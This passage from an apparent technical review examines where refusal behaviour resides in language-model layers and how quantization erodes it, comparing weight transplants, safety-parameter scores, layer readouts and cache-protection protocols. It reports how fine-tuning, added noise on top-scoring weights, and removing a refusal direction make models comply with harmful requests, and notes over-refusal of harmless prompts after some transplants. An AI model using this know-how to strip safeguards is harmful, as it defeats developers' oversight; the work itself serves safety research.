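These boundaries show where amplification stops producing more refusals, but layers outside them may still affect refusal. Adding layer 5 to the scaled range in Llama-2 lowers refusals from 297 to 189, close to the unscaled model's 169. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to dilution, in which an unrelated layer reduces the share of safety weights among the amplified ones. But layers 6 to 14 are amplified as strongly as before, so dilution can't account for a loss of 108 refusals. More likely, amplifying layer 5 changes the input to later layers, in which case layer 5 does affect refusal.

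The search also favours whatever makes the model refuse harmless requests, and a general tendency to refuse would do this as easily as an ability to detect harm.

Scaling also differs from rounding because it mostly strengthens what the layer already does, whereas rounding to 4 bits adds an error of around 12% to the weights with no preferred direction. If all seven matrices of a layer are multiplied by 1.2, the attention scores grow by a factor of $1.2^2 = 1.44$, and so does the combined effect of the value and output matrices. The output of the feed-forward part grows by a factor of roughly $1.2^3 = 1.73$, because three matrices contribute to it.

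Fine-tuning gives better evidence that the safety layers matter. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations, the share of AdvBench requests that Llama-3-8B answered rose from 5.8% to 44.4%. When Li and colleagues froze the safety layers during fine-tuning, it rose only to 9.6%. Freezing the same proportion of weights, chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, gave 43.7%, and freezing other runs of layers did not preserve refusal either. Freezing the safety layers gave limited protection when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. With 200 harmful examples added to 1,000 harmless ones, Llama-2-7B answered 68.3% of the requests with its safety layers frozen, compared with 93.5% without freezing.

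Changes to these layers therefore cause much of the loss when fine-tuning weakens refusal. But fine-tuning makes coordinated changes to meet a training goal, while rounding errors are not optimized toward any goal. A layer that fine-tuning easily repurposes could therefore tolerate 4-bit rounding well.

### Weight transplants

If a few layers hold what a model learned from safety training, copying them into a version without that training should make it refuse harmful requests. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with two pairs of models. The models in each pair share an architecture, but only one has had safety training. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, whose safety training used about 15,000 examples. The second is Llama-3.1-8B and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a fine-tuned relative.

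For each pair, they selected 30 harmful prompts from each of three collections, keeping only prompts that the aligned model refused and its twin answered. They copied chosen matrices into the twin and counted its refusals by hand.

| Copied weights | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
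| All feed-forward matrices | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

The feed-forward matrices transferred more refusals than the attention matrices in all six tests. In a larger test of the Qwen pair with 100 prompts, the feed-forward matrices transferred 61 refusals and the attention matrices 8. But a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, and a layer of the Qwen model about seven times as many. Zong and colleagues did not copy equal numbers of each, so their results don't show which kind matters more per weight. The feed-forward transplant also transferred more over-refusal. The Qwen twin declined 33 of 100 harmless prompts after it, compared with 2 after the attention transplant.

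The two model families differ in which layers transfer refusal. In Llama, nearly all of the transferable refusal is in the first half of the layers. Li and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3-8B. Copying the second half of the chat model into the base model improved its answers but produced no refusals. In the Qwen pair, the second half transfers at least as much refusal as the first. On the 100 prompts, it transferred 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half.

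To narrow down the location, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. Their greedy search starts with the unaligned twin, copies in the block from the aligned model that adds the most refusals, and repeats until every block has been copied. If blocks tie, it copies the one that produces more safe answers of other kinds. They ran the search for each combination of two model pairs and three prompt collections, and all six searches copied layers 8 to 11 first.

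The six-out-of-six result rests on tiny margins. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30. On one collection no block produced any, so only the tie-break decided the result. In the Qwen pair, the block tied with four others on SGXSTest, and it won by 7 to 6 on TwinPrompt and 10 to 9 on AdvBench. On the 100 prompts, it transferred 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 transferred 11. The models' replies were also randomly sampled, so repeating the test could easily reverse such leads. When the researchers copied both the attention and feed-forward weights of five consecutive layers, the first, middle and last five each transferred 8 refusals out of 100.

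The searches also suggest that adding aligned blocks can reduce refusal. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen twin's refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches contain at least one such drop. The search method may account for some of this. Each step keeps the best of several noisy results, which tends to inflate the count, but the last step has only one block left to try, so its count isn't inflated in this way. On the 100 prompts, the final drop was only from 64 to 61.

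Copying blocks separately and then together gives stronger evidence that they interact. In the Llama pair, the eight blocks transfer 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt when copied one at a time, and 21 when copied together. Several blocks evidently have to be present at once, as in the earlier case of a task that needs both layers. In the Qwen pair on AdvBench, copying the blocks separately transfers 47 refusals in total and copying them together transfers 27, so for many prompts any one of several blocks is enough.

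With just two pairs, it is hard to separate differences between model families from differences in training. The Llama pair may not isolate safety training. Zong and colleagues describe its aligned model as a fine-tuned version of Llama's instruct model. If its twin is the plain base model, the copied weights also contain what the model learned about following instructions.

### Expected Safety Impact

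A transplant needs an unaligned twin. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, use a score that needs only the model itself and a judge. If $s(y)$ is the probability the judge assigns to reply $y$ being safe, the model's expected safety $\mathcal S$ is the average of $s(y)$ over its replies to harmful requests. The Expected Safety Impact of weight $\theta_i$ is

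$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

This is a first-order score with the judge's verdict in place of the usual loss on text. The derivative is the change in safety per unit change in the weight, and $\sigma$ represents the weight's likely change. A single weight has no spread, so $\sigma$ is presumably the standard deviation of the matrix it belongs to. A weight with a derivative of 0.1 in a matrix with $\sigma = 0.2$ scores 0.02, while a weight with a derivative of 0.5 in a matrix with $\sigma = 0.02$ scores only 0.01.

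The difficulty is computing the derivative, because choosing a token is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. Qi and colleagues work around this as follows:

1. The model answers a sample of AdvBench requests.
2. They replace each chosen token with a vector of probabilities that puts nearly all its weight on one token (a Gumbel-softmax vector), which can vary smoothly.
3. A table of zeros and ones matches the model's tokens to identical tokens in the vocabulary of the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B.
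4. They trace the judge's verdict back through these vectors to every weight.

Adding random noise to the top-scoring weights tested the ranking. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that GPT-4o judged the models to have fully carried out after the noise was added. SNIP, the best of the older scores in this comparison, multiplies each weight by the gradient of an ordinary loss. Wei and colleagues had used it to find refusal weights.

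| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |

This is good evidence that the score finds weights that refusal depends on. Adding noise to a random 1% of weights has little effect, so noise alone is not the cause. Garbled replies don't inflate the figures, because GPT-4o counts a success only when the reply fully carries out the request. Replacing Llama-Guard with a different judge gave similar results. The paper doesn't give the size of the noise, so we can't match the damage to a bit width.

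Adding up the scores within each layer shows how they vary with depth. In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the high scores are mostly in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices and the feed-forward blocks. In mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward "experts", the high scores shift to the experts in the late layers. This suggests that protecting the middle layers is a poor choice for mixture-of-experts models.

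The emphasis on value matrices seems to conflict with the transplants, in which attention weights had little effect, but both results could be right. A value matrix in Llama-3-8B holds only about 2% of its layer's weights, but noise in it could disturb information about the request that the feed-forward part needs. Copying the same matrix into an unaligned twin would still not make the twin refuse.

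Among the methods that use uncompressed models, ESI comes closest to what an engineer needs for weight quantization. If weights are normally distributed, the typical rounding error at a given bit width is a fixed fraction of their standard deviation $\sigma$, so ESI is proportional to the first-order change in safety that rounding a single weight would cause.

The sum over a layer is less suitable for predicting rounding damage, because it adds absolute values, whereas rounding errors go up and down more or less at random and partly cancel. Suppose one layer has a single weight with a score of 10, and another has 100 weights with a score of 0.5 each. The sums are 10 and 50. With random signs, the typical totals are 10 and $\sqrt{100}\times 0.5 = 5$, which reverses the ranking. Squaring the scores before adding them would be a better guide. Qi and colleagues did not quantize their models,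 so neither version of the layer ranking has been tested.

### Recognizing danger before and after quantization

*Silent Alarm* does compare models before and after quantization. Its method reads words out of each layer just before the model starts to reply. For layer $\ell$, it estimates a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect of a small change in the residual stream at that layer on the stream at the end of the network. It then computes

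$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. The 100 highest-scoring tokens show roughly which words the layer's vector would promote if the remaining layers treated it in their average way. The method counts how many of these tokens are on a fixed multilingual list of safety words, such as "unsafe", "illegal" and "cannot".

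The study used 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. Its main statistic, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden request produces a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means no separation. A layer counts as important if its own AUC is below 0.3 or above 0.7. To measure whether quantization changes which layers are important, the study divides the number of layers that are important both before and after quantization by the number that are important in either version. For example, Qwen3-8B has 19 important layers at 16 bits, and the only change at 4 bits is that layer 17 is no longer important, so the overlap is 18/19, or 0.95.

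| Model | Important layers at 16 bits | Overlap at 4 bits | AUC at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Refusals, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.000 | 95.8 → 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19 | 0.95 | 0.979 | −0.006 | 75.4 → 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 0.90 | 0.973 | −0.004 | 70.6 → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 18 | 0.95 | 0.976 | +0.003 | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 | 1.00 | 0.895 | −0.041 | 38.3 → 40.3% |
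| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 2 | 0.00 | 0.593 | +0.086 | 0 → 0% |

The important layers stay nearly the same after quantization to 4 bits, except in the model whose refusal direction was deliberately removed. That model has only two important layers before quantization, 2 and 4, and two different ones afterward. With so few layers to compare, an overlap of zero means little.

But none of these models lost refusals at 4 bits, so the study had no damage to locate. A more informative test would use quantized models such as the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rates fell by more than 50 points in Kadadekar's tests.

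The shape of the profile also makes a high overlap likely. In the five models with a working readout, AUC stays near 0.5 in the early layers, then jumps to between 0.9 and 0.98 and stays there for the rest of the network. Once a layer writes the signal into the residual stream, every later layer inherits it and counts as important, even if that layer adds nothing to the signal.

This readout is only loosely related to behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop in AUC, yet the share of its replies that a grader judged harmful fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL separates forbidden from harmless requests as well as Gemma does, but phrase matching finds no refusals in its replies. Its training penalized unnecessary refusals, so its replies call the request illegal and offer an alternative. The word list also includes both words that signal danger and words used in refusals, such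 as "cannot" and "apologize". The low AUC of the model without a refusal direction could therefore mean that the model no longer prepares an apology, though it may still detect the danger.

*Silent Alarm* warns that the layers it identifies as important don't necessarily cause refusal. It also reports that a 4-bit model's behaviour changed noticeably when a few layers, chosen by the refusal direction instead of the word counts, were returned to their original weights. That would be a restoration test for refusal, but the paper gives no figures and doesn't name the layers.

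### Are these the layers that compression damages?

In Phi models, the safety layers found without compression seem to include the layer where compression harms refusal most. Li and colleagues place the safety layers of Phi-3-mini at 11 to 15. When Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of Phi-3.5-mini one layer at a time, rounding layer 12 caused the largest loss of refusals, 19.6%. This single match is weak evidence, because a layer picked at random from 32 would fall between 11 and 15 about 16% of the time. Layer 12 also wasn't an isolated peak, since nine layers each caused a loss of more than 10% when rounded.

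The layer most sensitive to compression in Llama-3.1-8B is layer 3, which does not match the layers linked to refusal in earlier Llama models. The safety layers of Llama-2-7B are 6 to 14, and the range Li and colleagues scaled in Llama-3-8B ends at layer 12. The results do agree slightly, because layer 9, which lost the second-most refusals, lies inside both ranges. In the cache scan, layers 6 to 12 lost an average of 3.6 refusals each and the other layers 2.8, but layers 2 and 3 lost 16 between them.

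To compare the cache scan with the transplants, the table groups the scan's layers into the same blocks of four. For each block, it shows how many refusals, out of 90 prompts, transferred when only that block's feed-forward layers were transplanted, and the total number of refusals lost when each layer's cache was rounded separately. For Qwen, the transplants and the scan used different 28-layer models.

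| Layers | Qwen: transferred | Qwen: lost in cache scan | Llama: transferred | Llama: lost in cache scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 9 | 45 | 0 | 19 |
| 4–7 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| 8–11 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| 12–15 | 13 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 16–19 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 20–23 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 24–27 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| 28–31 | – | – | 0 | 6 |

In Qwen, the first block accounts for by far the most lost refusals in the scan but ties for the fewest transferred refusals in the transplants. In Llama, layers 8 to 11 come first in the transplants and second in the scan, although three transferred refusals are too few to support a ranking.

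Gemma-2-9B allows a comparison within one model. In *Silent Alarm*, its early layers barely separate forbidden requests from harmless ones, and the separation is greatest at layer 25. Xu and colleagues found that layer 1 was the most sensitive to cache rounding. But rounding there lost only 5.4% of refusals, or two or three requests, so this mismatch isn't strong evidence either.

The methods are likely to disagree somewhat because they measure different properties. A layer can carry a refusal signal, have weights that transfer refusal to another model, or be sensitive to rounding, and none of these implies the others. The table shows how three hypothetical layers might behave.

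| Layer | Signal readable after it | Copying it creates refusals | Rounding it loses refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns tokens into usable features | no | no | yes |
| Writes the refusal signal, has no outliers | yes | yes | no |
| Passes the signal on | yes | no | no |

The first row may describe layer 0 of Qwen. If safety training hardly changed that layer, copying it from one twin to the other would do nothing. Rounding it badly would still corrupt the input to every later layer, including those that detect harm. This explanation is a guess until someone measures how much safety training changed each layer.

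The last row applies to later layers that only receive the signal from earlier layers. Rounding one of them changes only what that layer adds, so the signal remains unless the rounding error happens to counteract it.

A layer's fragility also depends on values unrelated to refusal. The cache scan used one scale for each layer's tensor, so a single outlier channel can erase a refusal signal in a channel with a much smaller range, as in the earlier rounding example. Xu and colleagues explain fragile layers by this difference in range, which neither a transplant nor a readout would detect.

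The comparison has two further weaknesses. It compares Phi-3 with Phi-3.5, and Llama 2 and 3 with Llama 3.1, which were trained differently. It also compares different parts of a layer, because the transplants point to feed-forward weights, which cache rounding does not change. A scan that rounded weights and counted refusals would be a fairer comparison, but the weight scans described earlier measured perplexity, mathematics, general knowledge or document retrieval.

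An engineer could settle the matter for a model such as Llama-3-8B by locating its safety layers, rounding only the weights of layers 6 to 12, and comparing the number of refusals lost with the number lost from rounding other blocks of seven consecutive layers. A 32-layer model has 26 such blocks, and testing all of them on 500 requests would take 13,000 replies, not much less than the 16,000 for an ordinary single-layer scan. A few control blocks would be enough for a first check, but if every new model needed the full comparison, locating refusal beforehand would save very little work.

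## Protecting the chosen layers: comparison with simpler selection rules

Finding the layers that refusal depends on takes thousands of judged replies or a long search through the uncompressed model. The effort is worthwhile only if protecting those layers saves more refusals than a simpler rule that uses the same amount of memory. A fair test would compare them with:

- random layers, drawn several times, to show whether any layers would do
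- the first or last layers, a rule that needs no measurements
- layers picked by an attention score
- layers ranked by perplexity, because a perplexity scan generates no replies
- finer scales in every layer, which beat restoring chosen layers in the accuracy tests by Hu and Ramachandran
- a slightly higher bit width in every layer.

As with the scan, researchers should choose the layers on one set of requests and count refusals on another.

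### Four models on AdvBench

Xu and colleagues compared three strategies for compressing the KV cache on AdvBench's 520 requests. The first keeps the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits, and the second does the same for the two layers with the highest attention scores. The third keeps every layer at low precision but gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. The table shows conditional flip rates, with the attention-chosen layers in brackets.

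| Model | Bits | No protection | Layers 0 and 1 | Chosen by attention | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.9% (5, 22) | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% (1, 2) | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% (2, 18) | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 92.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% (1, 2) | 2.7% |

In Qwen, keeping layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits preserves nearly all the refusals, while the other strategies preserve almost none. The attention-chosen pair takes just as much memory, so the choice of layers clearly matters in this model. In Gemma, both pairs include layer 1, the critical layer in its scan, but protecting either pair helps little, while quantizing in groups of 64 nearly solves the problem.

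Groups also give the best result in Mistral, though less clearly. Protecting them leaves 24 lost refusals out of 328, compared with 32 for the attention-chosen layers, 34 for the first two layers and 50 without protection. The differences of 8 and 10 between groups and the other two choices are about the size of Mistral's ordinary instability, since it loses 9 refusals with an 8-bit cache. Llama loses only 4 refusals without protection, too few for a comparison.

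The strategies use different amounts of memory. Keeping 2 of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits raises the average from 4 to 4.86 bits per value, which is 21% more memory than a uniform 4-bit cache. Xu and colleagues give the overhead as 7%, but that is the share of layers protected. Quantizing in groups of 64 values requires a scale and an offset for each group. If each takes 16 bits, they add 0.5 bits per value, or 12.5% at 4 bits and 25% at 2 bits, whereas the paper lists about 3%.

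Giving the methods equal memory would not change which one does better in each model. In Gemma, groups do better even though they use less memory (2.5 bits per value against 2.67). In Qwen, protecting only layer 0 uses 4.43 bits per value, slightly less than groups, and loses 5.4% of refusals instead of 88.2%.

### The scan's layers and the first layers

For Qwen, the protocol's choice happens to be the first two layers, which Xu and colleagues also use as a naive baseline. The comparison on AdvBench therefore can't show that a scan finds better layers than this simple rule. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence in a smaller experiment on the 63 prompts from the scan, where they protected either Qwen's first few layers or the layers with the highest single-layer flip rates. Without protection, the 4-bit cache loses 34 of 48 refusals.

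| Layers protected | Lost with the first layers | Lost with the scan's top layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 (layer 0) |
| 2 | 5 | 11 (0, 27) |
| 3 | 4 | 10 (0, 13, 27) |
| 4 | 8 | 7 (0, 13, 15, 27) |
| 5 | 6 | 9 (0, 12, 13, 15, 27) |

Beyond layer 0, the scan's ranking did no better than choosing layers in order from the input. Layer 27 came second in the scan because the scan used coarse rounding. On AdvBench, rounding that layer's cache with a single scale lost 56.3% of refusals, but rounding it with a scale for each token, as in the 4-bit cache, lost none. Rounding layer 1 alone also lost no refusals on AdvBench, yet protecting it along with layer 0 cut the losses in the 4-bit model from 28 to 10.

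Protecting more layers can increase the number of lost refusals. As Xu and colleagues extended protection from layer 0 to layers 0–4, one layer at a time, the number of lost refusals on AdvBench went from 28 to 10, 3, 30 and then 6. The jump from 3 to 30, when layer 3 was added, is too large to be noise. They suggest that a 4-bit layer handles clean output from a 16-bit layer poorly because its usual input would contain errors similar to its own. But the model was trained without such errors, and all five versions have a 16-bit layer feeding a 4-bit layer. Another possible explanation is that layer 3's rounding error partly offsets a later layer's error, in which case protecting layer 3 may let the later error have its full effect.

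The scan looks more useful in Phi-3.5-mini. With a 3-bit cache, the model lost 23 of 46 refusals. Protecting the five layers the scan ranked highest (2, 4, 9, 12 and 15) reduced the losses to 9, and protecting the first 13 layers reduced them to 8. This suggests that the five layers matter more than most, but neither the first five layers nor any other set of five was tested.

None of the tests protects randomly chosen layers, and the paper's random controls are channels within a single layer. This omission hardly matters for Qwen, because two layers picked at random from its 28 would include layer 0 only 7% of the time, and the attention-chosen pair already shows what happens when layer 0 is left unprotected. A random baseline is more important for Mistral, where 12 layers had flip rates above 10% in the scan. Keeping Mistral's most sensitive layer, layer 3, at 16 bits left 34 lost refusals,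 the same number as keeping layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits.

The tests also don't include a selection rule that ranks layers by perplexity. Such a ranking might have been enough for Qwen, whose perplexity rises sharply even with a 6-bit cache. If most of that increase comes from layer 0, a perplexity scan would have identified the layer without generating any replies.

### More bits in every layer

Xu and colleagues do not compare layer protection with a wider cache, but their results on the 63 prompts allow the comparison. The averages below exclude the small amount of memory used by the scales.

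| Cache | Average bits | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 4.00 | 34 of 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits, layers 0 and 1 at 16 | 4.86 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 5 bits | 5.00 | 37 of 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 6 bits | 6.00 | 17 of 48 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 3.00 | 23 of 46 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits, scan's top five layers at 16 | 5.03 | 9 of 46 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits, layers 0–14 at 16 | 9.09 | 6 of 46 |
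| Phi-3.5-mini, 4 bits | 4.00 | 14 of 46 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 5 bits | 5.00 | 0 of 46 |

In Qwen, protecting two layers works far better than using 5 bits in every layer, and better even than using 6. This is the study's strongest evidence that choosing which layers to protect can help. In Phi, a uniform 5-bit cache loses no refusals, while using the same memory to protect five chosen layers still loses 9.

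For Phi, Xu and colleagues prescribe keeping layers 0–14 at 16 bits. This takes three times the memory of the 3-bit cache and still loses 6.9% of refusals on AdvBench. A plain 4-bit cache loses 4.8% and takes less than half as much memory as this fix. In the abstract of the conference version, Xu and colleagues report that their fixes add 0–7% to memory use. That range excludes Phi, for which even their own figure is 47%.

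### Per-Channel Reduction

Layer protection suits Qwen and finer scales suit Gemma, so an engineer would like to know in advance which to use. Xu and colleagues propose a score for this, Per-Channel Reduction (PCR). They round the critical layer's cache to 3 bits twice, once with a single scale for the whole layer and once with a scale for each channel, and compare the flip rates:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with a scale per channel}}{\text{flip rate with one scale}}$$

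In Qwen's layer 0, a single scale loses 33 refusals and separate scales lose 15, so PCR is $1 - 15/33$, or 54.5%. A high PCR means that finer scales prevent most of the damage.

The reasoning behind the score concerns the range of each channel, which is the difference between its largest and smallest values. With $b$ bits, a shared grid must cover the widest range $R$, so its steps are $R/(2^b-1)$ wide. If rounding errors are spread evenly within a step, their mean square is one-twelfth of the step squared:

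$$\frac{R^2}{12\,(2^b-1)^2}$$

When channel $c$ has its own scale, its own range $R_c$ replaces $R$. Let $S$ be the set of channels that matter for refusal. The share of their squared error that separate scales remove is then

$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\mathrm{MSE}} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S} R_c^2}{R^2}$$

The bit width cancels out. Suppose the channels in $S$ have a range of 2 and an outlier elsewhere in the layer has a range of 16. The result is $1 - 4/256$, or about 0.98. At 3 bits, the shared steps are about 2.3 wide, more than the whole range of a channel in $S$, so rounding removes nearly all the variation in that channel. Separate scales reduce the steps to 0.29. If the channels in $S$ were outliers with a range of 15, the result would be $1 - 225/256$, or 0.12, and separate scales would hardly help.

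This formula predicts squared error, while the measured PCR counts changed replies. A large drop in error preserves no refusals if the remaining error is still enough to make the model comply with each request. The formula also requires knowing which channels matter for refusal, which the measured score does not identify.

The results for Qwen show how uncertain the interpretation is. Xu and colleagues attribute its moderate PCR to a partial overlap between outlier channels and the channels that refusal needs. Yet on AdvBench, rounding only the largest 5% of channels in layer 0 loses 16.1% of refusals, while rounding only the other 95% loses 75.1%, so most of the damage can occur without rounding the outliers.

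Small counts make the score unstable. Gemma's PCR of 100% comes from a drop in lost refusals from three to zero. Llama's 70.0% comes from a drop from ten to three, and one refusal more or less would move it by 10 points. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 20 AdvBench requests for Mistral, 90% of the scores ranged from 0 to 100%, although the median was close to the value for the full set.

### The four-step protocol

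Xu and colleagues turn the score into a procedure that takes about 35 minutes on a graphics card:

1. Scan the layers on at least 50 prompts and take the layer with the highest flip rate.
2. Count the layers whose flip rates exceed 10% and 20%.
3. Compute PCR at the critical layer, by default on 20 prompts, and use more if the uncertainty spans one of the thresholds.
4. Look up the remedy in a table.

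| PCR | Up to three layers above 20% | Four or more layers above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Critical layers at 16 bits | Critical layers at 16 bits |
| 30–70% | Groups of 64, critical layer at 16 bits | Groups of 64, top three layers at 16 bits |
| Above 70% | Groups of 64 | Groups of 64, top three or four layers at 16 bits |

The thresholds were chosen using eight of the models in the study, so success on those models is weak evidence that they will work elsewhere. None of the models has a PCR below 30%, so the top row is untested.

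The middle row of the table doesn't match what they did. Four models have a PCR from 30 to 70%, and each received a fix other than the one listed.

| Model | PCR | Fix by the stated rule | Fix applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | Groups, layer 0 at 16 bits | Layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits, no groups |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | Groups, layer 12 at 16 bits | Layers 0–14 at 16 bits, no groups |
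| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | Groups, one or three layers at 16 bits | Groups only |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | Groups, layer 3 at 16 bits | Groups only |

For Yi, another passage in the paper gives a third answer, a higher bit width. The stated rule might have worked in Qwen, since protecting layer 0 does most of the good there. But in Mistral, the one model where Xu and colleagues report AdvBench results for such a combination, groups plus three layers at 16 bits left 35 lost refusals, compared with 24 for groups alone. (Those three layers were not the scan's top three, because the researchers had taken them from an earlier round of labelling.)

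The most serious problem is again in Qwen. Its PCR is 70.6% on the default 20 prompts and 74.2% on the whole of AdvBench. Only two of its layers exceed 20%, so either value leads an engineer to use groups of 64 alone, which leaves 88.2% of refusals lost. Only the intermediate set of 63 prompts leads to a better choice, even though using more prompts is supposed to settle borderline cases.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that PCR predicted the right direction for all ten models they tested on 200 fresh AdvBench requests. Judging by their note on Mixtral, they counted a prediction as right if PCR was above 30% on both the original and the new prompts. All ten models meet that criterion, including Qwen and Phi, where groups of 64 restored none of the refusals lost in this experiment.

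A better test used OLMo-2-7B, a model from a family outside the original study. Its PCR was 100%, so the protocol prescribed groups. Using groups cut the flip rate from 58.0% to zero on 200 AdvBench requests. On the 63 prompts, it recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals, compared with 66.7% for keeping the critical layer at 16 bits. The prediction was right, but a simple rule of always using groups would have led to the same choice.

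That simple rule matches the fix applied in seven of the nine main models. The exceptions are Qwen, where layer protection is clearly better, and Phi, where a 4-bit cache would have been better than the prescribed fix. The 35-minute procedure is therefore worth running for only one of the nine models, and only if the engineer departs from the table.

### Other remedies that choose no layers

Instead of using groups of 64, KIVI, an existing method, makes the scales finer by giving each key channel its own scale and dividing the values into groups of 32. With a 4-bit cache, it cut Qwen's flip rate from 90.3% to 13.8%. Protecting layers 0 and 1 lowered the rate further, but KIVI needed no scan. It also never raised the flip rate in tests of eight models at 2 and 4 bits.

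PCR was a poor predictor of how much KIVI would help. At 2 bits, KIVI recovered 22.1% of the lost refusals in DeepSeek-7B (PCR 87.5%) and 97.2% in Mistral-Small-24B (PCR 75.0%). Across the eight models, the rank correlation between PCR and recovery was only 0.14.

The score did better with rotation, which mixes the channels before rounding so that no single channel contains an outlier. At 2 bits, rotation reduced the flip rate from 91.7% to zero in Gemma, from 80.2% to 47.3% in Mistral and from 58.1% to 42.1% in Llama, but raised it from 80.2% to 92.4% in Qwen. The gains follow the order of the models' PCR values. With four models, that order would occur by chance one time in 24.

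As an even simpler remedy, Xu and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to refuse requests involving illegal activity, violence or other harm. The table compares this prompt with the prescribed fixes.

| Model | Bits | No protection | Prescribed fix | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 0.6% |
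| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 20.1% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 11.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.7% | 6.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 79.9% |

In three of the six models, a one-paragraph system prompt preserved more refusals than the prescribed change to the cache. The two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable, because those for the system prompt appear to use a full-precision model with the same prompt as their baseline. Such a prompt could also make a model refuse harmless requests. At 2 bits, where the damage is worst, the prompt raised the flip rate in Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma.

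### Protecting individual weights

A layer is a large unit to protect if refusal depends on a small share of its weights. Critical Weight Protection, a method that Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, propose for weight quantization, scores each weight $\theta$ separately:

$$\mathrm{SafeScore}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

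Each $I$ is the average squared gradient of a loss, which takes little compute and estimates how sharply the loss curves around that weight. The loss is computed on AdvBench for $I_{\text{safe}}$ and on a set of ordinary instructions for $I_{\text{gen}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly general importance lowers a weight's score. A similar score measures importance for fairness, using pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The method adds the two scores, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. Each 1% of weights kept at 16 bits adds 0.12 bits to the average per weight, plus the space to record their positions.

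Subtracting general importance from safety importance is questionable if the aim is to preserve refusal. With $\beta = 1$, a weight with a safety importance of 5 and a general importance of 2 gets a score of 3, while a weight with importances of 8 and 7 gets a score of 1. The method would protect the first weight, although an equal rounding error in the second does more harm to safety. Subtracting makes sense only if the underlying quantizer, such as AWQ, already protects the weights that matter for general ability.

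Adding the fairness score also divides the bit budget between two aims. In Llama-3.1-8B, one measure of stereotyping, for which 50 is ideal, was 65.1 before quantization, 66.1 after GPTQ and 64.3 after AWQ. Quantization did so little damage on this measure that the bits used to protect fairness might be more useful elsewhere.

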